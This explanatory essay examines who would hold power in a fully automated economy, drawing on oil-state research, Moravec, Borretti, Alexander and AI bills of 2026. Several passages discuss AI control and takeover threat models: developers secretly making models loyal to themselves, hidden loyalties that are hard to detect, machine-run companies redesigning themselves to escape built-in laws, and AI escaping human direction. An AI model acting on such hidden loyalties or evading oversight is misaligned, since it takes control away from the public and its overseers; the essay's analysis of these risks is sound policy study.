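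The owners' power could also grow if classes stopped depending on each other, however many AI companies there were. This would require AI and robots that can replace workers, managers and soldiers. A feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and peasants. Industrialists needed healthy workers who could read, which gave them a reason to support public schools and medicine. Owners of capable robots would need none of these people. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots, which grow the family's food and build its houses. The family sells nothing and pays no wages, so the state has no transactions to tax.

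That family would soon run into the closure problem. Its robots would need chips, copper and spare parts from hundreds of industries, so it would have to keep trading with other owners, which the state could tax. Carvalho also suggests the elite might form a club whose members trade only with each other. This seems more plausible and would exclude everyone else just as effectively.

The remaining amplifier is a collapse in human skills, which can happen only if people learn less as AI improves. Suppose an AI system goes from outperforming half of all programmers to outperforming 85 per cent. Students then have less reason to learn programming, and if enough of them give up, the same system may outperform 95 per cent of the next generation without improving. Employers then automate more jobs, which discourages more students. But people do not always react this way. Carvalho notes that after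 a computer beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players studied its moves and got better at the game.

### What citizens can withhold

Citizens have leverage over their rulers because they can withhold labour, taxes and military service. According to Carvalho, European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened industrial production and the elites' own safety.

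Strikers' leverage depends on how much production they can stop. Suppose workers produce 60 units out of every 100, and a third of them strike for a year. Their employers lose at least 20 units, so they would lose less by granting a pay rise worth 10. If workers produced only 3 units, employers would lose 1 unit to the same strike, and none would concede 10 to end it. A few workers in an essential job could still stop far more production than their own, but only until machines could do that job.

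A government that lives on taxes from wages needs people to earn and, for the most part, to pay willingly. Taxpayers have often demanded a say in return. If wages disappeared, so would the tax on them, just as more people needed welfare. Carvalho expects the government to make a deal with the AI companies in that case, which would give them considerable influence over what it spent the money on.

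Military service has also brought political rights. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men from the age of 19 who had served in the war. Binder argues that citizens have influence over the state because it needs them, and that they would lose this influence if they neither paid taxes nor served as soldiers. Protest might also weaken. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest.

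The 2023 essay *The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Adam Smith, who wrote that people get their dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. The essay raises the worry that full automation would leave people who don't own the machines dependent on the benevolence of those who do, because withdrawing labour gains workers nothing if no one wants it. One reader replied that governments don't have to ask for charity because they collect taxes by force. The reader argued that voters in a democracy would keep their formal power, and doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive a large share of national income.

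That is a fair account of how the law would work, but it leaves open whether officials would keep obeying voters they did not need. The closest evidence comes from countries whose governments depend on oil revenue.

### What oil money did to governments

Oil brings in a great deal of money and employs few people. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that lives largely on such income from abroad. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether oil makes governments less democratic. He scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy and controlled for its income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, and whether it was an advanced industrial country.

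Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A state as reliant on them as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of GDP, would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale. The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross calculated that a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points within five years if its income had been $800 a head, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

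Exports of other minerals had a similar effect to oil exports, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the argument about leverage, since farming employs many more people than mining for the same value of exports.

Ross was less able to explain how oil made governments less democratic. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies were more democratic, but accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Accounting for government spending reduced it by 7 per cent, and accounting for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. Oil states spent more on their armed forces, but Ross found no evidence that they had more soldiers.

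A more serious difficulty is that oil states may differ from other states in ways that have nothing to do with oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in 2011. They collected data going back to 1800, compared each country with its own past, and found no evidence that oil or minerals hindered democracy. They judged that at most eight of the 53 countries that relied on such resources had suffered, and that the rest had benefited or been unaffected.

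Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so more than half of the years covered contain no useful evidence. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above that level became democratic at almost the same rate as the rest. After 1980, countries below it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it, or five times the rate if the threshold is $500 per person.

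Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Ross was defending his own earlier conclusion, and a turning point is easy to find in old data if you look for one. But the result also appears when they compare countries with their own past, and it holds for any turning point between 1982 and 1990.

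In *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, Cassidy (2019) used geology to separate the effect of oil from that of the institutions that attract drilling, and also found that oil production impedes democracy. According to Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, researchers still don't agree that oil harms democracy in general, but there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian governments.

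### Would automation make every state a petrostate?

Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". The evidence on oil supports part of this. Dictators who can live on income from machines should find it easier to stay in power, as dictators with oil income do. There is much less reason to expect that income to turn established democracies into dictatorships, because the countries likely to automate first are mostly rich, and in Ross's data oil did little harm to rich countries.

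This is only partly reassuring, because machines would replace people in many more roles than oil does. Even in the most oil-reliant states, fuel exports were worth less than half of GDP, whereas a machine economy could produce nearly everything. Oil states still need workers and soldiers. The shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and spent heavily on his army. But in late 1978, striking oil workers nearly stopped the country's exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. With automated wells and an automated army, he might have stayed in power.

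Ownership is another difference. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to harm democracy when governments took the profits from private companies. In a machine economy with private owners, the government would get its money by taxing those owners. It would then depend on a few thousand rich people instead of millions of ordinary ones, an arrangement closer to Carvalho's elite than to Kuwait.

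### Could the owners be next?

Fernando Borretti doubts that rich owners would fare any better than workers. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (Borretti, 2026) argues that machines first make workers unnecessary, then make owners unnecessary, and finally displace the human rulers of states. The argument assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply, but it does not require machines to rebel.

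The claim about workers follows almost directly from the premise, since employers would have no commercial reason to hire people except where customers prefer a human. Borretti's date of 2036 or earlier looks too soon, given how little industrial work humanoid robots did in 2026. Workers might also keep some power even if nobody needed their labor. In Borretti's account, the state taxes the machine economy and pays people enough welfare to live on, but the essay doesn't explain why a state that didn't need them would do so. Either people's votes would still count or the rulers would be generous.

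On Binder's figures, giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take only about 1 per cent of what the machines made after ten doublings, and one owner with a few per cent of the machines could pay for it alone. This abundance is a good reason to expect that somebody would feed the people whom no one employed. But those people would have no say in how much they received, and no way to object if the giver changed his mind.

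Borretti makes a more original argument, that a state could seize the machines from their owners. In this scenario, a state at war wants factories that belong to private shareholders. The shareholders sue, but they have no army and do no useful work. They have only a legal claim to a share of the profits. The state would not have to fear discouraging work and investment, because obedient AI would carry on regardless. In Borretti's example, the AI that runs a missile company notices that generals and members of Congress have replaced the board, and goes back to building missiles.

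The oil seizures of the 1970s support this part of the argument. Almost every oil exporter in the developing world took over foreign companies' assets, and Andersen and Ross report that government revenues grew dramatically. The companies were among the largest in the world, but their contracts did not prevent the seizures. These governments took a bigger risk than the government in Borretti's scenario would, because oilfields need engineers, who can resign.

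But those owners were foreigners, and local owners have more ways to defend themselves, such as financing parties, hiring former officials and buying newspapers. Carvalho expects AI companies to become so entangled with the armed forces and intelligence agencies that the boundary between company and state disappears. A government would find it hard to seize the company whose software ran its army. Borretti replies that the rich have less political power than people think, and that no state would let a company keep its own autonomous weapons. That reply is more convincing for a property developer or a pension fund than for the few firms that supply the military's AI.

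Courts and elections also protect owners, up to a point. A government that obeys its courts cannot simply take a factory. But it can still raise taxes, and voters who no longer depend on investors for jobs would have less reason to keep investors' taxes low. Owners might therefore lose much of their income lawfully, without a war.

This step depends on whom the machines obey. Borretti assumes that they work for whoever holds the legal title, so the state could take control of them by changing an entry in a government register. If they obeyed their founder personally, the state would have to defeat or persuade the founder. If they obeyed the government in any dispute, private owners would already have little more than a right to collect dividends.

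The last step in Borretti's argument, from human rulers to machine rulers, relies on competition between states. People are slow, need sleep and know a fraction of what AI systems know. A state whose AI can launch a counter-attack before its leaders wake up has an advantage over one that waits for them. States that keep people in charge therefore lose, and in the end human leaders choose only from lists of options that machines have prepared.

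This is the weakest step, because speed matters a great deal in shooting down a missile but very little in deciding whether to claim a neighbour's territory or how much output to give to citizens. A ruler could hand missile defence over to AI and keep the other decisions. States can also arrange their weapons so that they don't have to hurry, for example by keeping nuclear submarines that would survive a surprise attack, which let a government wait for hours before it responds.

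Natural selection also requires the losers to disappear, and conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945. A state that is somewhat slower than its neighbours may lose influence and still keep its human government for a very long time. The argument would be stronger in a world of frequent wars between fully automated armies, where one defeat could be final. Even then, competition would give states more reason to cut payments to citizens than to replace the ruler, since keeping one person in office costs almost nothing.

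### Why the fortunes might not last

If neither the state nor the machines displaced the owners, they might become a permanent aristocracy. L Rudolf L's essay on capital after AI describes a world where nobody can rise by talent or work, so people matter only because of what their ancestors owned. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) gives eight reasons to doubt this forecast. Two of them, that AI might kill everyone or that it might take charge and abolish property, don't apply if the machines are obedient.

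His best reason is that governments may tax the fortunes away. Voters now put up with billionaires partly because growth seems to depend on them. They might be less patient with immortal plutocrats who did nothing, and Alexander thinks such taxation is "pretty likely". The tax would not have to be high. Suppose everyone earns the same return and saves the same share of it, and the government takes 2 per cent of all wealth each year and divides it equally. The gap between each family's wealth and the average, as a share of the average, would halve in about 34 years, however fast the economy grew.

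Large families could also break up fortunes. If an owner and each descendant have four children, each great-grandchild inherits a sixty-fourth of the fortune. If the economy doubled every year, each inheritance would grow to the size of the original fortune within six years, but each heir's share of total wealth would still be a sixty-fourth of the founder's. Alexander doubts that this would change much, because some rich people would not divide their property.

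Saving could create new fortunes without closing the gap with people who are already rich. Alexander supposes that everyone receives $50,000 a year from the state and that investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. A person who invests half has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent everything has only the next $50,000. Someone who began with $1 billion now has $1 trillion, which is 40,000 times the saver's fortune, the same ratio as between their original investments.

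The rest of his reasons concern how much inequality would matter. There are about 3,000 billionaires, and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, so if people settle other planets, most might never meet anyone much richer than themselves. People might also have so much, in the real world or in virtual ones, that extra money could buy them little except prestige. These possibilities would make an aristocracy easier to live with, but its members would still hold power on Earth, where they could decide what the machines built.

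Alexander's argument about taxes assumes that voters can still direct the government. He recognises this, and suggests that officials check the written rules that AI companies give their models. If a rule tells the model to follow its parent company in a conflict, the White House could ask the company to put the government first. He thinks this would be easy to get now and could matter enormously later.

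### Who commands the police and the army?

One reader of *The benevolence of the butcher* estimated that 99.9 per cent of what capitalists have is legal title and the expectation that other people will enforce it. Whoever commands the enforcers has more power than the owners, because they can decide which titles to honour. Owners would therefore govern a machine economy only if they commanded its automated police and armies, or could rely on a government that did.

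Commanders have always depended on the people below them. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd whose officers had ordered them to fire on protesters joined the protest instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Coup plotters also depend on the people they recruit, any of whom might inform the authorities. If a coup needs 500 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of informing, the chance that nobody does is less than 1 per cent. If it needs five people and an army of robots, that chance rises to 95 per cent.

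Recent work on AI-enabled coups focuses on this need for accomplices. A head of government could order military AI to obey him personally, even if his orders were illegal. A developer could secretly make a model loyal to itself, and every copy the army bought would share that loyalty. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and persuasion. An official who owned no shares could do some of these things, and even a billionaire with shares in many companies might not be able to do any of them.

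Cassidy found no sign that oil production leads to more coup attempts, although it makes control of the government much more valuable. This small piece of evidence suggests that wealth alone is not enough to bring about coup attempts, and that would-be rulers have also lacked forces willing to follow them. Automation could provide both the wealth and the forces.

Obedient machines could also make coups harder if they accepted only lawful orders. Soldiers may follow a popular general who breaks the law, but these machines would not. However, an army would have trouble confirming that it had bought such machines, because finding a hidden loyalty in a large AI model is much harder than testing whether a tank works.

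Rival owners might restrain each other too. Suppose five people each control a fifth of all armed machines. Three of them could overpower the other two, but any two of the winners could then turn on the third. Each of the five has reason to fear being that third person, so all may prefer to leave things as they are. Alexander similarly argues that perhaps no AI company could assemble a majority of powerful allies against the government.

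This balance is fragile if one owner's machines multiply faster than the rest. If one person's machines double every nine months and everyone else's double every year, that person will match the other four combined after six years. The other four would have to act together before then.

Elections depend on command in a similar way. A president who loses and won't leave needs guards, officers and officials to keep obeying orders, and many of them would refuse. With an automated force, someone would have to transfer control to the winner, and the loser might be the only person able to do it.

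## What could keep the economy under human control, and would it last?

Any plan for keeping a machine economy under human control has to specify who will enforce it, because whoever commands the armed machines can ignore shareholders and voters. In the 1990s one roboticist proposed that machine-run companies should police each other and that people should live on the taxes those companies paid.

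### Moravec's long retirement

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Hans Moravec expected fully automated companies to be running industry by about 2050. Robots would not spend wages in shops, so money would pile up with the companies' owners while everyone else ran short. He thought the majority would vote to change this, and that Americans could do it through Social Security, the public pension system. The government would tax the robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth.

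The tax would also give companies a reason to serve people. Suppose companies produce 100 units a year and owe 40 in tax. The government gives the 40 to people, who spend it on the companies' products, and the companies need that income to pay the next year's tax. As a group, they can't earn it by selling to each other. The scheme counters both Alexander's loop of firms that serve no one and the shrinking share of household spending that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

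The tax works only if it grows with the economy. If it stayed at 40 units while output doubled ten times, it would fall from 40 per cent of output to about 0.04 per cent. An ordinary tax on profits might raise nothing, because a company that spent all its income on new machines and could deduct the cost at once would have no taxable profit. The government would have to tax output or assets instead.

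Moravec relied on voters to protect their pensions. Only people would vote, and companies would have no right to life, so the government could fine, restrict or dissolve them. Each company would also have the law built in. Its planning system would judge possible actions by a much simpler set of rules, including human rights and limits on monopoly. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies withhold services from an outlaw, or use force against it. Antitrust clauses would make a company split up if it grew too large.

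Charles Platt, who interviewed Moravec for Wired in 1995, objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. According to the extract in Elon University's database of predictions, Moravec agreed, "It is unstable," and added that everything would depend on how people created it. The objection is most serious if the companies run copies of the same software, because whatever fault made one an outlaw might also affect its police.

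The police would have more time to deal with an ordinary tax cheat. If law-abiding companies paid half their output in tax and reinvested the rest, and a rogue company reinvested everything, the rogue would need about 25 years on Binder's figures to grow from a thousandth of their combined size to match it. Someone would probably notice the unpaid tax before then.

Space would be harder to police. Moravec expected high taxes on large facilities to drive much of industry off the Earth. If a parent company failed, its distant division would have no taxes to pay and no human customers, and it would redesign itself until its built-in laws had little effect. He expected these former companies to develop faster than the Earth's economy, and suggested that the police clauses might have to cover planetary defence. Even on Earth, people would rule mainly through votes and taxes. The Futurist's *Robots*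 (1999), which summarises Moravec's later book, describes robot corporations that people own in name only and that repair and reproduce themselves at will.

Built-in laws also require engineers to set what a very capable AI will and won't do, and nobody could do this reliably in late 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, warned the prime minister in November that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

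### Keeping AI from supporting itself

Governments could instead try to stop independent AI from arising. Millidge, who expects such AI to dilute human wealth, proposes preventing any population of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. Under this proposal, an AI could still run a business process or organise an event, but only people would pursue their own aims over many years.

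Preventing AI from trading may matter most. A program that can copy itself can't pay for the computers its copies need unless it can hold money, and one that can earn money might buy a great many machines even if it can't copy itself. State laws that deny AI legal personhood make it harder for AI to trade on its own account, whereas the property rights that Assadi recommends would allow it.

Regulators would enforce the ban, mainly by requiring that people be able to inspect and overrule AI systems. Millidge is fairly hopeful about this, arguing that governments have held back nuclear power and genetic engineering for much weaker reasons.

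The ban would probably weaken gradually. A power station takes years to build, so AI that runs industry must make either long plans or a long series of short ones. An AI that renews the same order every week for ten years has in effect carried out a ten-year plan, though no single renewal would look like a breach. Millidge thinks some capable systems will probably escape human direction in the long run, regardless of the law. The ban is meant to gain time until people can merge with machines and keep up with them, which nobody yet knows how to do.

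### Inspecting machines before they multiply

In Ely and Szentes's market, slightly faulty machines take over because buyers' checks are imperfect and no single firm gains by making them stricter. A government could impose stricter checks on everyone. Its inspectors would study a master version of the software, for months if necessary. Each new machine would then receive an exact copy, and a quick comparison with the master would reveal any difference.

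Mass production keeps the cost per robot down. If a million robots run the same version, a $10 million study costs $10 per robot. The delay would also slow growth only a little. If every new machine in an economy that doubled yearly had to stand idle for 90 days before starting work, the doubling time would rise from 12 months to about 14, ignoring wear. But because the robots run the same version, any fault the inspectors missed would be present in all million of them.

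Comparison stops working once robots learn on the job, since two that started out identical soon differ. Regulators could let robots learn but forbid them to pass on what they had learned, so that every new machine started from the master version. If everyone obeyed, machines would inherit no differences for natural selection to act on. But the owner of a robot that had spent a year learning to repair pumps would be tempted to copy its skills. The number of machines to check would also double every year, so the number of human inspectors would have to grow from 1,000 to a million within ten years, and machines would soon be doing most of the inspecting instead.

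The closest current proposal applies to AI models rather than robots. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If each model took six months to produce the next, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations in three years from six to four.

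### Approving chips and power

It may be easier to control what machines need than how they behave. A machine economy that can't make all its own parts depends on whoever makes the rest, which are likely to include advanced chips. Governments could keep chip factories under human management and require approval for every shipment, without having to understand any machine's software. If they let the supply of chips grow by 10 per cent a year, the machine economy would in time grow no faster than that, and would take at least seven years or so to double.

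This would limit the number of machines but not what they made. In the worst outcome of Ely and Szentes's model, people own all the electricity and still consume nothing. To raise people's income, governments would have to attach conditions, such as selling chips only to companies that had given the public a set share of their output.

A refusal would also take effect slowly, because chips already in use would keep working and machines could draw on a stockpile. Smuggling would weaken it further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that in early December members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China. The safeguard would disappear once machines could make their own chips without human staff. Electricity is harder to ration because anyone with land can put up solar panels, though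 a solar farm big enough to matter is hard to hide.

Two American bills deal with inputs, but only the computers that AI runs on, not robots or steelworks. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a ban on building new AI data centres. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would require a federal plan that includes proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud computing.

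### Shares for workers, or a fund for everyone

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman is more concerned about who gets the income. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, he imagines a robot that does a worker's job and earns the same pay. The worker keeps the income and gains free time if she owns the robot, but loses her job if her employer owns it. Freeman therefore proposes that workers own part of the machines that replace them, through employee trusts, share options, profit-sharing or discounted share purchases. He has less faith in unions, which have weakened in rich countries, or in redistribution, which ageing populations and tight budgets limit.

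Timing matters a great deal for this plan, because a firm loses one reason to share ownership once it has no staff. Freeman (2018), in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, urges governments to experiment while companies still need people to introduce the new machines. Part of his case is that firms do better when their staff have a stake, because people work harder and smarter. Shares that come with a job also don't reach people without one, and Freeman notes that employee stock ownership plans had stalled at about 10 per cent of private-sector jobs in the United States.

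People can also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for very little, and ownership of industry soon became highly concentrated.

Freeman also suggests sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Citizens could not sell their share of such a fund, and it could pay everyone a dividend. Suppose a country of 100 million people has a machine economy that produces $1 trillion a year, and a public fund owns 20 per cent of it. Companies reinvest half their output and pay the rest to their owners. The fund receives $100 billion a year, or $1,000 per person. If output doubles every 20 months, as Binder estimates for an economy that reinvests half, the annual dividend reaches $8,000 after five years and $64,000 after ten, at constant prices.

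These figures assume that the fund keeps its 20 per cent and passes on everything it receives. If it lost a tenth of its stake with each doubling, the dividend after ten years would be about $34,000. If the companies' managers paid out 5 per cent of output instead of half, the first dividend would be $100. A 10 per cent tax on output would raise the same $100 billion in the first year, whatever the managers paid out. The fund's advantage over a tax is that its shares carry votes, which could be used to replace the managers.

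Alaska shows how such a promise can weaken. The state has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but its constitution protects only the fund's capital, not the yearly payment. In 2016 the governor, facing a large budget deficit, cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision the next year. Voters then elected a governor who promised full dividends, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required. Alaskans could still vote, but in a less democratic country a public fund might strengthen the ruler, much as oil revenue seems to have done after governments took it over from private companies.

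### What governments were considering in December 2026

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for a "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check on them, and AI should benefit the public. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the target date as 27–28 November 2027, when Manchester hosts the G20 summit.

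The compact is still a set of principles. Burnham would need American and Chinese consent, and Washington resists international regulation, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of Politico's reporting. Burnham's warning about AI systems that could "build themselves" referred to AI that develops better AI, not to factories that build factories.

American legislators have proposed more specific controls, but none has become law. Hashim and colleagues consider the first three bills in the table the serious ones on advanced AI. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

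| Bill | Main measure | Effect on machines that build machines |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on the growth of capabilities | Could slow the AI that runs them |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Could keep that AI off the market |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation by independent bodies, with no binding federal safety standards | Could block a dangerous model |
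| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Would outlaw AI able to run a whole economy |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | No new AI data centres | Would limit computing power, not robots |

As their sponsors and reporters describe them, none of these bills limits how many robots or factories a company may use robots to build. Under the first three, a robot maker using an approved model could double its output every year. Two other bills mention self-replication. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Sherman, proposes federal research on how to monitor AI systems for it and prevent it. The Risk Evaluation Act, as Congress.wiki reproduces it, includes self-replication among the test findings that the federal plan must summarise. Both bills treat self-replication as a property of AI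 systems, alongside traits such as self-preservation and scheming.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring human approval of inputs. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre set limits on what goes into developing advanced models, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If companies released a new model every six months, they would have produced three more generations by then. The simpler AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to suspend or shut down advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Like Turing's switch, this safeguard fails once people depend on the system.

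The superintelligence ban is far broader. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a power that Moravec also wanted governments to keep. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, by the sponsors' own account, current models can already do this. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans.

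AI companies have made their own proposals, including a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. That test suits sudden disasters, but it would probably miss a planning system that spent ten years moving output from hospitals to steelworks, because no one would be in imminent danger on any particular day.

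### Would rivalry undo the limits?

Binder doubts that any ban on a machine economy would hold. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from developing or importing the robots and AI, and the temptation to break the ban would never go away. Suppose 50 countries could build a machine economy, and each had a one in a thousand chance of breaking the ban in any year. The chance that at least one would break it within 14 years would be about 50%.

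Leaders already cite rivalry as a reason not to stop. Amodei wants to slow AI development but rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His policy has since become less permissive than that statement suggests, and by December a White House task force had given leading AI developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

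Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine did. Many governments that could have built a bomb chose not to because of treaties, inspections and alliances. But governments would be more tempted to break a ban on a machine economy, because it would make their countries richer, which a bomb doesn't.

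Robots and factories are easier to count than software. A country that broke an agreement would need mines, power stations and steelworks, which take years to build, so other countries would have some time to impose sanctions or start building as well.

A treaty that limited only the number of machines would still let rival countries compete by paying their citizens smaller dividends and reinvesting the difference. The country that reinvests most pulls ahead, so governments that wanted to protect dividends would also have to agree on a minimum payout.

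### Could the limits last too long?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) describes the opposite danger, arguing that AI could keep an institution and its aims in place for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Institutions have usually changed because their founders died, their successors wanted something else, or their soldiers stopped obeying, and AI could remove all three causes.

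Written rules can already last almost unchanged. Suppose each stored digit has a one in a thousand chance of corruption in a year. If an archive keeps five separate copies, compares them every year and uses the majority value for each digit, the chance that a digit ends up wrong falls to about one in a hundred million a year. An AI could be stored in the same way. When officials disagreed about what a rule meant, they could ask an exact copy of the AI that had first applied it. AI police could compare their software with the archive and replace any member whose software had changed.

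The same methods might have kept Moravec's distant companies lawful, since each could have carried its own archive and guards. They would also make inspections of copying much more effective. But the methods preserve everything in the archive, including any mistakes its makers missed.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such stability is possible but don't claim it is likely. They assume engineers can make AI reliably pursue a chosen aim, which the AI Security Institute's warning suggests nobody can yet do for very capable systems. The institution would also need most of the world's economic and military power, or rivals could overthrow it. Competition is therefore the greater threat to human control until some group of governments or owners gains that power. After that, the order they set up might be almost impossible to remove.

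That would be a disaster if the order were bad. If Britain's rulers had been able to lock in the laws of 1800, the slave trade would still be legal and few Britons could vote. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in September 2026 that companies that succeeded in controlling superintelligent AI would create history's most intense concentration of power. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes him describing AI that obeys "a tiny handful of people". If those people used it to make their rule permanent, later generations could not use strikes, mutinies or successions to change it.

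Governments could try to protect the power to change the rules instead of the rules themselves. Germany's constitution does something like this. It forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but allows most others. AI enforcers might guarantee that elections took place, that losers handed over command of the robots, and that voters could reset the dividend. Someone would still have to decide at the start who could vote. If the founders adopted Moravec's rule that only humans may vote, and made it permanent, later voters could not change it even if they became convinced that some machines were persons.
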